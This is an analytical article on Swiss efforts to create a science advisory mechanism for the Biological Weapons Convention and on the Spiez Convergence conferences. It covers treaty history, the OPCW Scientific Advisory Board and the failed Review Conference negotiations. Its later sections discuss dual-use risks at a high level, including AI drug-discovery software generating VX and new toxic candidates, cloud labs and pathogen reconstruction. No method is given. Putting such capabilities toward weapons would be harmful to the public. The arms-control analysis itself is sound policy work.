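# Swiss proposals for a science advisory body under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Spiez Convergence conferences

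## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing scientific advisers

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975 as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 189 states parties, meaning countries bound by the treaty. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of such weapons. The convention also bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring them.

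The convention was set up without an organisation to implement it. It has no inspectors to check compliance and no permanent group of scientists to advise its members on what new techniques in biology mean for the ban. Switzerland has asked for such a group in a series of working papers, which are non-binding documents in which states argue for a position.

### A ban that covers future science

Article I of the convention bans biological agents and toxins unless they are held for a permitted purpose, and does not list particular germs. In the wording that UNODA reproduces, states promise never to hold agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Arms control specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, a laboratory may keep a few vials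 of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but holding tonnes of the same bacteria would breach the treaty, whatever purpose the owner claimed. States also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

Because the rule depends on purpose, it also covers pathogens and toxins that nobody has discovered yet, as Richard Guthrie, a long-standing reporter of BWC meetings, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The problem of future science was already familiar when states negotiated the treaty. *‘Within the next 5 to 10 years, it would probably be possible…’*, an essay on the disarmament website The Trench, recalls a 1969 briefing in which the US Department of Defense told a Congressional committee that within five to ten years "it would probably be possible to make a new infective microorganism". States have since confirmed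 the broad reading at their Review Conferences, which are held roughly every five years to review the convention and take its main decisions. A United Nations committee text from the 2011 conference applies Article I to all scientific and technological advances relevant to the treaty, in the life sciences and other fields.

The criterion settles whether a new technique falls under the ban, but governments still need someone to explain the technique before they can decide what to do about it. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, accepts that the convention remains comprehensive. It points out that new science can still change how useful biological weapons look to a government, make outbreaks easier to detect, or weaken export controls. For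 example, customs officers can hold up a shipment of bacteria, but they can do little about a genetic sequence that one laboratory e-mails to another.

In CBW Events' *A return to scientific and technological developments* (2024), Guthrie makes the related point that identifying a relevant development is not enough, because someone must then work out its implications. His examples are artificial intelligence, where he expects more implications to emerge than are now apparent, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, where he asks how regulation could prevent hostile use.

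States differ greatly in their ability to do this work at home. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, cites a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of "dual-use research of concern", meaning peaceful research whose results could be used to cause harm. Meanwhile, the number of countries whose researchers published on biotechnology rose from 31 in 1990 to 113 in 2018, according to Revill and colleagues. Governments with large laboratories can consult their own experts, but others have few to consult. Their agreement counts just as much, because BWC meetings work by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no state party objects.

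### How states have reviewed science so far

Article XII of the convention, as quoted in UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, calls for a conference five years after entry into force to review the convention's operation, and this review "shall take into account any new scientific and technological developments". Strictly read, the article requires only one conference, but states have made such reviews a regular practice, and the UN secretariat has prepared background papers on new science for the delegates, for example in 2001.

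A background paper can summarize five years of scientific change for delegates, but it won't cover a discovery made the year after, and nobody has the job of following up on that discovery. The Trench attributes this weakness to the treaty's design, because Article XII requires states to look at science but they never created an institution that could act on what they found.

Proposals to fill the gap are almost as old as the convention. Revill and colleagues list several:

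- In 1980 Argentina suggested a system for the periodic evaluation of science and technology.
- In 1986 the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts.
- In 2001 the European Union called for a scientific advisory panel.
- In 2006 twelve Latin American states proposed a flexible follow-up mechanism in which government experts would analyse new biotechnology.

So the wish for regular advice has never belonged to one political camp.

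From 2003 states also met every year between Review Conferences, usually first in a Meeting of Experts and then in a Meeting of States Parties. In 2011 the Seventh Review Conference made science a standing agenda item for the 2012–2015 programme, as UN Geneva (2011) reported. Science shared the time with two other standing topics, and each of the two annual meetings lasted five days, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP).

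Revill and colleagues summarise a 2016 assessment by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, that found faults in the meetings beyond the shortage of time. States had fixed the subjects up to five years ahead, so the meetings could not easily take up a fast-moving development. Non-specialists supplied too much of the input, the sessions allowed little real exchange, and states that raised specific questions did not get answers. Even after a good discussion, conclusions had to wait for the next Review Conference, because states dispute whether a Meeting of States Parties may take substantive decisions. Iran has consistently opposed giving it that power.

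The 2016 Review Conference then failed to agree on a new programme. A Meeting of States Parties agreed on one in December 2017, and from 2018 science had its own two-day annual expert meeting, known as MX2. This was an improvement, since the first session could take up genome editing as a special topic. The United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on review of developments* (2019) shows the limits of the format. Ninety-six delegations attended, with three independent experts as guests. On each substantive topic, the report names the states that spoke and then adds that "various views were expressed". The chair wrote a fuller summary on his own responsibility, and the meeting noted that his paper "had not been agreed and had no status".

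That year, one state party proposed that the meeting recommend a scientific advisory committee. Some delegations could not support this on procedural grounds and others disliked the wording, although several were ready to endorse a structured review in more neutral terms. The delegations eventually asked the chair to mention the proposal in his summary, which had no formal status.

MX2 also depended on what states chose to bring. Forman and colleagues found that only twelve states parties and the Non-Aligned Movement, the large group of mostly developing countries, submitted papers on science or science advice between the Eighth and Ninth Review Conferences, which they attributed partly to a lack of resources. The science presented at the meeting was therefore what a dozen or so governments had the staff and interest to write about.

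### The board that advises on chemical weapons

People who want scientific advisers for the BWC usually point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its implementing body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has a Scientific Advisory Board. The OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) sets out the rules for the board, which has 25 members. States nominate candidates, and the OPCW's head, the Director-General, consults the states before appointing members, aiming for a range of disciplines and a fair distribution among regions. Members come from universities, industry, research institutes and defence organisations. They serve as independent experts for three-year terms, with a limit of two consecutive terms.

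The board reports to the Director-General, who uses its work to advise the member states and their two decision-making bodies, the Conference and the Executive Council. He can also set up temporary working groups, each with a single question and a deadline. The board adopts its reports by consensus, but when members cannot agree on a conclusion, the report records the minority view. This matters for the BWC because it shows that a consensus rule need not give each scientist a veto over what the others report.

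*The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board, SAB* (Mogl, 2013) gives an example of this work. The chemical treaty's list of most tightly controlled substances includes two biological toxins, ricin from a plant and saxitoxin from marine organisms. The OPCW must have ways to verify them, but its inspectors' on-site equipment could not identify either one. A temporary working group compared the available methods and recommended screening samples with an antibody-based test, then confirming the results with liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separate a sample into its components and identify them by mass.

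The chemical treaty has a scientific advisory board because it has verification. France first proposed a scientific council in 1987, during the negotiations, arguing that new science could undermine the checks diplomats were designing. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* traces the idea from there. Negotiators agreed to have a board but left vague how it would divide responsibilities with the OPCW's other organs. Because of this, a preparatory commission spent the four years before entry into force without settling the board's terms of reference. States adopted them in December 1997, seven months after their first conference. By then the treaty required them to have a board, and they had a Director-General and a secretariat to help with the drafting.

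Some states reject the comparison with the BWC. At the 2019 expert meeting delegates warned against too simple a parallel, given the differences between the two treaties. Of the 42 states parties that answered a survey by Revill and colleagues, 39 called a review mechanism important or essential. Among the reasons the other three gave was that the convention had no verification for a mechanism to serve. (The survey went to all 183 states parties of the time, and the authors do not treat the answers as representative.)

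The objection has some force, because inspectors generate a steady supply of technical questions and the BWC has no inspectors. The BWC also has no Director-General to receive a report and respond to it, though Forman and colleagues suggest a senior UNODA official might do this. But much of the OPCW board's work has little to do with inspections, and similar questions arise under the BWC. Forman and colleagues describe a 2016 question about the molecular structure of certain chemicals; the board's answer led the United Kingdom to change how it applies the Chemical Weapons Convention at home. In 2014 the board also reported on the convergence of chemistry and biology, and its working group on artificial intelligence reported in March 2026, according to the document list on the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page.

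### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

States came closest to giving the BWC a similar structure in the late 1990s, when a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group worked on a protocol, a legally binding supplement to the convention. The protocol would have added verification and an organisation modelled on the OPCW. The last draft, dated May 2001, described a scientific advisory board of independent experts chosen from as wide a geographic range as possible. It said the new organisation's conference "may direct the Director-General to establish" the board, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires one.

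The Trench cites the word "may" as evidence that negotiators never came close to agreeing that they needed scientific advice. One verb is weak evidence for that, and some delegations may have preferred to settle the details later. The talks broke down soon afterwards, and the planned organisation was never created.

An advisory body would now have to be added to a treaty that is already in force. A formal amendment would invite states to reopen other articles, so in practice proposals go to a Review Conference, where one objection can stop them. Even a body approved there might not be permanent. The convention's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, needs a new mandate and budget every five years. Some states will also accept progress on science only alongside progress elsewhere, above all on Article X, which concerns peaceful cooperation and the exchange of technology. The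 Ninth Review Conference in 2022 nevertheless decided to work towards a mechanism, and a Working Group of states parties was still negotiating its form in 2026.

### The two Swiss institutions

Switzerland's foreign ministry, the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, negotiates in Geneva and submits the Swiss working papers. On its web page *Biological weapons*, the ministry calls the lack of effective verification a major shortcoming and advocates a body of experts to deal systematically with advances in science and technology.

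The technical knowledge comes from Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for nuclear, biological and chemical protection (Capper 2012, *New weapons may "present a slippery slope"*), which is part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection. The BWC has no organisation that could investigate an alleged attack, so the UN Secretary-General relies on experts and laboratories that governments put forward, including Spiez.

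People from the laboratory have also chaired the OPCW's board. Stefan Mogl, then head of the laboratory's chemistry department, was chair in 2012, and Christophe Curty was chair in 2021. According to OPCW (2022), Curty gave the board an overview of Spiez Laboratory. In August 2013 Mogl explained the board to a BWC expert meeting in Geneva. He told the delegates that such a body works if they phrase their questions clearly, keep them to science, and do not use it to avoid a political discussion of their own. He claimed that the board he had led had never made a recommendation that needed correction, but acknowledged that states had not used some of its advice because they could not reach consensus on it. A year later Switzerland began the Spiez Convergence conferences, which inform both treaties' communities about the overlap of chemistry and biology.

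## The Swiss argument and the body Switzerland asked for

Switzerland was asking for a scientific mechanism before the Spiez conferences began. On 11 December 2012, its disarmament ambassador in Geneva, Urs Schmid, told a Meeting of States Parties that he welcomed the new standing agenda item on science but that the convention also needed an "effective mechanism" to review the life sciences regularly and systematically (Schmid 2012). He also wanted a permanent exchange between diplomats and life scientists, so that each group could alert the other to developments with consequences for international security.

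Schmid argued that biological techniques were becoming faster, cheaper and easier to use, and were spreading to more people and places. This could improve public health, but it could also help weapons spread. States had not yet held any major discussion of what this meant for the ban, and he thought they needed to do groundwork before they could agree on rules. He closed with the convergence of chemistry and biology, which he saw as a reason for the two treaties' communities to cooperate more closely. He did not propose a membership, a mandate or a budget.

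### From a general request to a standing body

A year later Switzerland put the idea into a two-page working paper, *Establishing a dedicated structure for the review of developments in biological science* (2013). In CBW Events' *The 2013 Meeting of States Parties* (2013), Guthrie describes the delegation presenting the paper. Switzerland granted that the current meetings reviewed science better than earlier ones had, but argued that a systematic and comprehensive review needed a new structure. The Swiss were prominent in that afternoon's session, which Schmid chaired and Mogl opened with a presentation on convergence as a member of an OPCW working group.

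Switzerland made its fullest case in August 2015, in two papers submitted to the annual expert meeting. The chair reproduced extracts from both in an annex to the Biological Weapons Convention's *Report of the Meeting of Experts* (2015). In the first, Switzerland explained how computing, nanotechnology and robotics were speeding up the overlap of biology and chemistry. Laboratories would be able to make known toxins by new methods, and perhaps entirely new toxic chemicals. The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions would still ban these substances as weapons, but states had to keep checking that no gap opened between the two treaties. Switzerland doubted that existing reviews could do this reliably, because they might lack the necessary "breadth, depth and quality of expertise" even when everyone acted in good faith.

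The second paper dealt with what to build instead, and Switzerland derived each feature from a feature of the science:

- Discoveries were coming faster, so the reviewers had to meet regularly.
- The material was technical, so the reviewers had to be technical experts.
- Experts would disagree about which advances mattered, and Switzerland thought they should, so they needed a setting that encouraged debate.
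- Plenary sessions did not offer such a setting, so the review had to take place apart from them.

Switzerland asked the Eighth Review Conference, due in November 2016, to create a "standing arrangement" with "realistic resources". The same week, it sought allies at its lunchtime event for delegates, *Developments in Science & Technology Relevant to the BWC* (2015). The programme included an assessment of the existing review process by Piers Millett of the consultancy Biosecure and a talk by a member of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. In December Switzerland submitted another paper, on examples of dedicated review processes.

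### The rival designs of 2016

By then other governments had their own ideas, and they differed most over who should take part. In a limited model, states choose a small committee of experts. In an open-ended model, any state party may send experts. A hybrid model combines the two; for example, a small group might draft reports for a larger one to discuss. When Revill and colleagues surveyed states parties for their 2021 study, 23 of the 42 that replied favoured limited participation and 12 favoured some form of open-ended participation.

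Four proposals show the range:

- Russia wanted a scientific advisory committee of 20 members from the convention's three regional groups (Western, Eastern European and Non-Aligned), according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. The Russian draft, which appeared as Biological Weapons Convention (2016), provided for annual reports and a combined report to the next Review Conference.
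- The United States wanted a process open to every state party, in which technical experts would contribute to each year's work plan. In 2015 it had described an open-ended working group that would read the scientific literature and then consider whether new knowledge had made biological weapons more virulent, cheaper or easier to produce.
- The United Kingdom proposed that a group of government experts assess how new science might affect the operation of the convention.
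- India had suggested a panel of experts nominated by states parties. In 2015 it said it was ready to explore other ideas too, provided that states led and drove the review.

The proposals also differed in purpose. Russia's committee would have looked at possible misuse, benefits for the convention and ways to manage biological risks within countries. Iran stressed sharing know-how and technology. Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted a joint paper, and Spain called for a politically independent process.

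Guthrie's daily reports on the preparatory meetings, in BWPP's *Preparing for the Eighth Review Conference* (2016), describe the trade-off as delegates saw it in April. An open-ended body includes everyone in principle, but it costs more and is harder to organise than a selected committee. A committee is also more flexible, but it leaves most states without a seat, and the choice of members can become political.

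Switzerland submitted a general paper on strengthening the review process in April and a four-page paper in July on who should sit on a review body, but neither was a detailed rival to these plans. BWPP reported that Switzerland used the July paper to collate the points on which the various proposals agreed and differed. Many delegations praised it as a guide to the options. Russia then suggested that the governments that had written papers try to produce a joint proposal. India replied that countries without a paper might also have an interest, and the chair agreed that any consultations should include them.

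### How the Review Conference ended without a mechanism

By August 2016 no delegation had spoken against reviewing science, and Guthrie judged the chances of developing the proposals further to be high. States had also shown their dissatisfaction with the existing arrangements in April, when they dropped the official background paper on new science from the list for the conference. The secretariat had compiled such papers mostly from national contributions, and few delegations seem to have found the format useful.

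However, the science mechanism would be one part of a package that also covered the programme of meetings and the secretariat's mandate, and nobody expected a separate decision on it. Consensus on the package required every state to accept the balance among its parts. States were still arguing about whether any meeting between Review Conferences should be able to take decisions. Some said states needed to be able to respond to a new technique or a disease outbreak without waiting up to five years for the next Review Conference. Others feared that such meetings would advance a few favoured subjects and neglect the rest.

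The conference opened on 7 November and was due to close on 25 November. On 23 November its president, György Molnár of Hungary, circulated an informal proposal that included a dedicated working group on science and technology. States did not agree on it. The Trench reports that the conference ended with no decisions on future work, and that members of all three regional groups blamed a single delegation. States kept the secretariat's three posts, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. A meeting in late 2017 was to decide whether and how the annual programme would continue. The proposal for a scientific body could therefore fail without anyone rejecting it on its merits.

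### The argument of 2017

Switzerland tried again on 17 November 2017, shortly before that meeting. Its two-page paper, *Need to establish a BWC Science and Technology Review Process* (2017), based a recommendation on three premises.

The Swiss argument began with the claim that scientific developments underpin all the operational articles of the convention. New techniques do affect export controls, national laws, help for a country under attack and cooperation on peaceful biology. But states value these subjects differently. In the survey by Revill and colleagues, 16 of 17 Non-Aligned respondents called international cooperation an important or essential subject for a mechanism, compared with 7 of 16 in the Western Group. A body serving every article would need a very broad range of experts, and its members' governments would still disagree about what it should study first.

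Switzerland next argued that the convention must keep pace with science to remain effective. At the 2015 expert meeting, the OPCW had likewise predicted that discoveries would come faster than the review cycles of both the biological and chemical weapons conventions. CRISPR, for example, had recently come into wide use between two Review Conferences. However, a standing body is only one way to keep pace. The United States pointed out in August 2016 that states could hold Review Conferences more often if five years was too long to wait for decisions. That would shorten the delay but would not by itself supply better analysis.

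The third premise was that states already largely agreed. Switzerland wrote that there "seems to be broad agreement" on the need for a dedicated process, and that the existing proposals had many elements in common. It cited fourteen working papers submitted since 2011, along with Molnár's informal proposal. Switzerland had written five of the fourteen papers itself, which makes the list weaker evidence than it appears. The other nine came from a politically varied group that included India, Iran, Russia and the United States, so interest was wide. But Russia and the United States disagreed about who should take part, and Iran wanted the review to promote transfers of technology.

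Guthrie had drawn a more cautious conclusion from the same debate. In April 2016 he found broad consensus that states needed a better and lasting way to review science, but no clear common ground on how to create one. His reading fits the evidence better, because states mostly agreed on aims, such as timely information, and disagreed about membership and control, which they have to settle before a body can exist. States also decide by consensus, so broad agreement is not enough. One respondent to the later UNIDIR survey did not think a mechanism was justified until states had set up an institution for Article X.

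Switzerland concluded from these premises that an "expert-driven" review process should be a core element of any programme of work before the next Review Conference. It reasoned that all states should be able to support such a process because it would strengthen every substantial article. That inference is doubtful, since a state can benefit from a measure and still withhold its consent to win a concession elsewhere. The term "expert-driven" also raised the main dispute, which was over who should lead the process. India had insisted on control by states, and many delegations in April 2016 had wanted governments to lead, with experts providing technical input.

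In December 2017, states reached consensus on "retaining the previous structures" of annual meetings, according to the Biological Weapons Convention's *Report of the 2019 Meeting of States Parties* (2019). They gave science its own yearly expert meeting, MX2, but did not create a permanent body for it. Switzerland submitted technical papers on genome editing and other advances to those meetings in 2018 and 2019.

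### What Switzerland specified and what it left open

Switzerland was most definite about independence. In 2015 it wanted experts to lead the review, at a distance from the plenary, so that policy disputes would not shape the technical findings. The experts would reach factual conclusions and base any recommendations on science. Governments would then discuss policy in their regular meetings. This partly answers India, since states would keep control of what happened after the experts reported.

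The Swiss argument assumes that technical and political questions can be separated. In 2016, some delegations thought they could be, while others warned that the boundary was complicated. If a new method for making a toxin appears, chemists can establish how much a small laboratory could produce with it, but whether that amount is worrying depends partly on who might want the toxin and why. Revill and colleagues add that scientists may not know the convention's politics well enough to recommend policy. Even so, 32 of the 42 states in their survey wanted a mechanism that would make recommendations on scientific and technical issues, nearly as many as the 36 that wanted analysis.

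On membership, Switzerland said in 2015 that suitable experts worked inside and outside government, in both the public and private sectors, a broader pool than the British group of government experts. In 2017 it gave no number of members, no selection procedure and no preference among the limited, open-ended and hybrid models. It offered to build on earlier proposals "in a flexible manner".

Switzerland's 2017 paper also left open who would set the reviewers' agenda, though Switzerland wanted them to look for new opportunities to further the convention's aims as well as for possible misuse. A body that sets its own agenda avoids the rigid topic lists of the earlier meetings, but it may alarm governments that want control. Switzerland asked for realistic resources in 2015 and named no sum in 2017. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs says it also seeks working groups on specific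 topics under the convention, which would allow some of the work to be done in smaller pieces.

The Swiss position became more specific up to 2015 and less specific afterwards. In 2012, Schmid asked for a mechanism and an exchange with scientists. By 2015, Switzerland wanted a standing technical body. After the failure of 2016, it asked for a process whose form others could help decide.

In November 2022 Switzerland submitted a three-page paper to the Ninth Review Conference, and *CBW Events' Switzerland and the Biological Weapons Convention* lists its title as "Establishing a BTWC Science and Technology Advisory Process". Earlier Swiss titles had referred to a review. The word "advisory" fits a body that answers to someone who needs advice. Germany, with the Netherlands and Sweden, had already proposed an "advisory forum" of experts in 2019. A title is weak evidence of a new policy, though,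 and the Swiss foreign ministry's web page still calls the idea a "review process".

### Objections to a body of experts

Critics of a small committee worry that governments would choose its members for their loyalty. Russia's plan would have spread the seats across regional groups, which prevents one region from dominating but does not make individual members independent. Switzerland relied on separating the body from plenary debate and on drawing experts from both inside and outside government. Neither measure removes politics from the selection, because someone must still nominate the experts and a state that distrusts the list can object to it.

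An open-ended body avoids the contest for seats, but poor countries may not be able to afford to send experts to Geneva. Sponsorship helps. In August 2016, Australia, Canada, Ireland, Switzerland and the European Union supported 35 experts from 24 countries to attend the preparatory meeting. But such support depends on donors, and a week's attendance does not give a country the laboratories or staff to contribute on equal terms. A small committee costs less and could reserve places for poorer regions, but most countries would have no expert on it. These trade-offs make a hybrid attractive. Revill and colleagues suggested that states explore one because the two basic models need not exclude each other.

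Either kind of body needs money, which the convention has struggled to collect. In April 2016, states owed roughly $400,000 in agreed contributions from several years. Revill and colleagues thought a mechanism could combine compulsory and voluntary contributions. Voluntary money is easier to obtain from willing governments, but a body that relies on it may have trouble planning and may look dependent on its donors.

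The Swiss design offers some protection against a single state's veto inside the body, because Switzerland expected experts to disagree and wanted them to debate their differences. But one state could still block the body's creation or any action on its reports. Meetings between Review Conferences might act on a report sooner, but states dispute whether those meetings can take decisions. In August 2016, Guthrie noted that delegates were denying they could, even though the preparatory meeting they were attending had been called by a decision of the 2015 Meeting of States Parties. Switzerland could only try to make its proposal acceptable to every state, which probably explains why it left so much of the design open in 2017.

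## What the Spiez Convergence conferences do, and how they present AI and synthetic biology

The Spiez Convergence conferences have brought scientists, company researchers and arms control officials together roughly every two years since 2014 to discuss new work in chemistry and biology. They grew out of a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board that studied the overlap between the two sciences. In its final report, the group noted that industry was making more and more chemicals with biological processes, such as fermentation by microbes. In 2014 it recommended regularly assessing what this meant for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Spiez Laboratory started the conferences in response, according to the laboratory's *Annual Report 2023* (2024).

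Mogl had already proposed something similar in 2013. His slides for BWC delegates listed, as future work, a structured process to monitor convergence for both treaties, "possibly inside and outside of regimes". Switzerland needed consensus to create such a process inside the BWC, but it could host a conference on its own.

### Chemistry making biology, and biology making chemistry

The organisers called one part of the 2014 programme "Chemistry Making Biology – Biology Making Chemistry", which is a fair definition of convergence as the series uses the word. Chemists now synthesise parts of living things, such as DNA, which biologists can then put into a cell. Manufacturers use enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, to produce industrial chemicals. The other part of the programme covered "enabling technologies" that speed up both kinds of work. In the organisers' own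 account of the series, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022), Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues argue that the life sciences now depend so heavily on instruments, engineering and data processing that it makes little sense to assess any one technique in isolation.

Toxins show why this matters for the treaties. The Royal Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention and convergent trends* (2013) explains that features such as contagiousness and an incubation period clearly separate biological weapons from chemical ones, but that the distinction is difficult for toxins, which are poisonous chemicals from living organisms. The plant toxin ricin, for instance, is not alive and cannot spread between people. It falls under the BWC, which covers toxins of any origin, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it harms people through its chemical action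 on the body.

If someone found a new way to produce ricin, the bans in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the BWC would still apply, but the production might go unnoticed. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are designed around certain kinds of factory and certain listed substances, and the BWC has no inspections. The conferences therefore spend much of their time on production methods. Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* describes their aim as discussing how new science may affect the production of toxic chemicals, toxins and microorganisms, and what that could mean for arms control.

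### How a conference works

Spiez Laboratory runs the series with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. The Swiss foreign and defence ministries support it. The organisers choose the topics and invite speakers whose research could affect the treaties. The speakers come from universities, start-ups and multinational companies, and the audience also includes government officials who work on chemical and biological weapons.

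The choice of topics matters because there is far too much science for the conference to cover. In 2022 the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said that chemists were adding more than 15,000 new substances a day to the main chemical registry. A few people at two Swiss institutions choose the topics, and no state party has asked them to do so.

A speaker first explains the state of a technique, including what it still cannot do. The participants then consider who might misuse it, what else they would need, and whether it might also help detect or counter a weapon. A separate policy discussion covers the consequences for the treaties. Brackmann and colleagues report that the invitation often prompts speakers to think about misuse before they arrive.

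The treatment of 3D printing shows how this works over several editions. The early worry was that people could avoid export controls by printing the equipment for making weapons. In 2016, speakers described welding defects and limits on productivity. Two years later, participants narrowed the question to parts that can withstand heat and corrosive chemicals. Only experts with industrial machines could print such parts, and the organisers thought individuals were unlikely to have these machines soon. In 2022, Brackmann and colleagues wrote that the technology had not developed as people had first feared, which a single meeting in 2014 could not have shown.

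After each of the first five conferences, Spiez Laboratory published a report of between 41 and 48 pages. In 2016 the team included three outside rapporteurs, and one of the four session chairs was a British Foreign Office official. The laboratory took responsibility for the text and stated that it did "not reflect an official Swiss position" (Schmidt and Mogl, *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016*). This gives speakers and rapporteurs some freedom, since nobody has to negotiate the wording with governments, but it also means that no government has to respond. The conference adopts no decisions, and states parties have given it no mandate.

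The Swiss government has nevertheless associated itself more closely with the conferences. In September 2022 Michaela Schärer, director of the federal office that includes the laboratory, called the conference part of the Swiss government's arms control strategy and a Swiss contribution to "an active science and technology review" (OPCW 2022). Foreign diplomats could reasonably read the conference reports either as independent technical work or as part of the case for the review body that Switzerland wanted.

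### The editions so far

| Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| 6–9 October 2014 | Chemistry making biology and biology making chemistry; enabling technologies |
| September 2016 | Biological manufacture of chemicals; 3D printing; CRISPR; large biological datasets; DNA as a storage and building material; tacit knowledge |
| 11–14 September 2018 | CRISPR; synthetic biology; automated chemistry; nanotechnology; 3D printing; bioinformatics and big data |
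| September 2021 | Artificial intelligence in drug discovery, among other subjects |
| September 2022 | Automated chemical synthesis; synthetic biology; deep learning; drug delivery |

There was no conference in 2020, but the series resumed its even-year schedule with conferences in 2022 and 2024. The organisers have since widened its scope slightly. Spiez Laboratory's current description of the series, *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026), mentions international export controls as well as the two conventions.

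The organisers deliberately revisit some subjects. Mogl and Schmidt (2018) explained in *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*, a briefing on the third conference, that a second look shows how fast a technique is progressing and allows better predictions. Revisiting subjects also lets the organisers drop some of them. Brackmann and colleagues found that many developments need continuous monitoring, but that others can be set aside because their direct effect on the treaties seems negligible. This helps governments with few scientists judge which alarming headlines they can ignore.

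### Synthetic biology and genome editing

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and systems, often from synthetic DNA. The conference first covered it in 2014 as an example of chemistry making biology, because it depends on chemically made building blocks. In 2016 participants discussed engineered cells that work as small factories, which companies still had difficulty bringing to market.

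By then genome editing had become a political subject, and United States officials had listed it as a threat. Schmidt and Mogl described CRISPR as a simpler and more precise way to edit genes, with uses in medicine, agriculture and industry. They also covered gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a whole population by making offspring more likely to inherit it. Researchers hope to use them against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Schmidt and Mogl rated the importance of gene drives for weapons as "probably modest" and treated them mainly as a lesson in how to communicate risk. They advised diplomats to beware of hype and keep policy responses proportionate.

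More specifically, they concluded that convergence could affect the scope of the treaties' bans, but that most developments affected how states carry out the treaties. Their example was factories that make very potent medicines. These plants resembled in many respects the facilities supervised most closely under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they generally produced too little for its declaration rules to apply. The example concerns how states should adjust their paperwork and inspections, a question that a scientific meeting can usefully raise before diplomats have to negotiate an answer.

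By 2018 CRISPR had become easier to use, faster and more widely available, but many uses were still at an early stage. Medical researchers had trouble delivering the tool to the right cells and avoiding unintended edits. In synthetic biology, companies were already manufacturing complex molecules, but engineering a living system remained difficult. Mogl and Schmidt still considered tacit knowledge important, meaning the practical skill that people learn by doing an experiment and cannot easily get from a written description. They expected the need for this skill, and the cost of materials and equipment, to hold back groups without state support.

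Participants at the same conference also identified cloud laboratories as a trend that could weaken this barrier. In a cloud laboratory, robots carry out experiments using standard procedures, following instructions that scientists send over the internet. The participants asked whether someone could use such a service for a hostile purpose or attack it remotely. According to Mogl and Schmidt, the discussions had shifted their focus since 2014 from materials and equipment to information, automation and remote manufacturing. That shift makes export controls less useful, but automation also creates records, and the two saw new opportunities in this for oversight and verification.

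Brackmann and colleagues use the COVID-19 pandemic to show what DNA synthesis and shared data can do together. Companies began work on vaccines shortly after the virus's genetic sequence appeared, and a Swiss research team had a reconstructed virus to study 33 days after the data became public. The same ability could help someone who wanted to start an outbreak, but Brackmann and colleagues argue that the risk becomes relevant only when building a pathogen is easier than obtaining a natural sample, or when the attacker wants to alter it. By this test, the risk depends on what a technique adds to the options a hostile actor already has. That will change as the technique gets cheaper and more reliable, so the risk has to be reassessed over time.

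### How artificial intelligence entered the programme

Artificial intelligence had no heading of its own in 2016. The closest topic was "omics", the large-scale study of all the genes, proteins or other molecules in an organism. Scientists could collect this data much faster than they could interpret it. Schmidt and Mogl described the task as moving "from reading to understanding".

The 2018 conference covered AI under the heading of big data, and Mogl and Schmidt gave it one slide in their briefing. They described it first as a way to make sense of vast amounts of information, but also noted that machine learning could predict how well chemical reactions would work and suggest new structures with improved properties. They ended the slide by calling for reliable safeguards but did not describe any.

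Three years later, a speaker at the fourth conference demonstrated this concern with a concrete example. He came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines. The organisers had asked for a talk on how such technology could be misused, which the company's scientists later admitted they had never considered. They normally used their software to avoid toxic molecules, but for the talk they tested whether it could find them.

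In less than six hours, the software generated about 40,000 molecules that met the team's criteria. They included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, and other known chemical weapons, although none of these agents were in the training data. The software also generated many new molecules and predicted that some would be more toxic than the known agents. The team published the result in 2022 and withheld details of the method. Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, who had helped organise the conferences, was a co-author in a personal capacity.

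The result was a list of predictions. The team did not make any of the molecules or check whether a chemist could. No one tested the toxicity of the new ones, and a computer estimate can be badly wrong for an unfamiliar structure. Brackmann and colleagues called the work a wake-up call but also argued against the more alarming readings. They said the exercise had not found a gap in the ban, because any of these molecules would still count as a chemical weapon if someone used it as one. They added that an attacker would have an easier time with a known agent than with an untested one.

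These points limit what the experiment shows about the danger in 2021, but they do not remove the policy problem. Customs officers and inspectors work largely from lists of known substances, and a new molecule would be missing from every list even though it would be illegal as a weapon. The experiment also showed that a small company could get this far with a tool built for medicine, and nobody there had previously seen a reason to worry.

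In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and had grown working viruses from some of the designs. These viruses do not infect people, and expert biologists did the laboratory work. But the 2021 experiment was open to the strong objection that nobody had made what the computer proposed, and that objection no longer holds for AI-designed biology in general.

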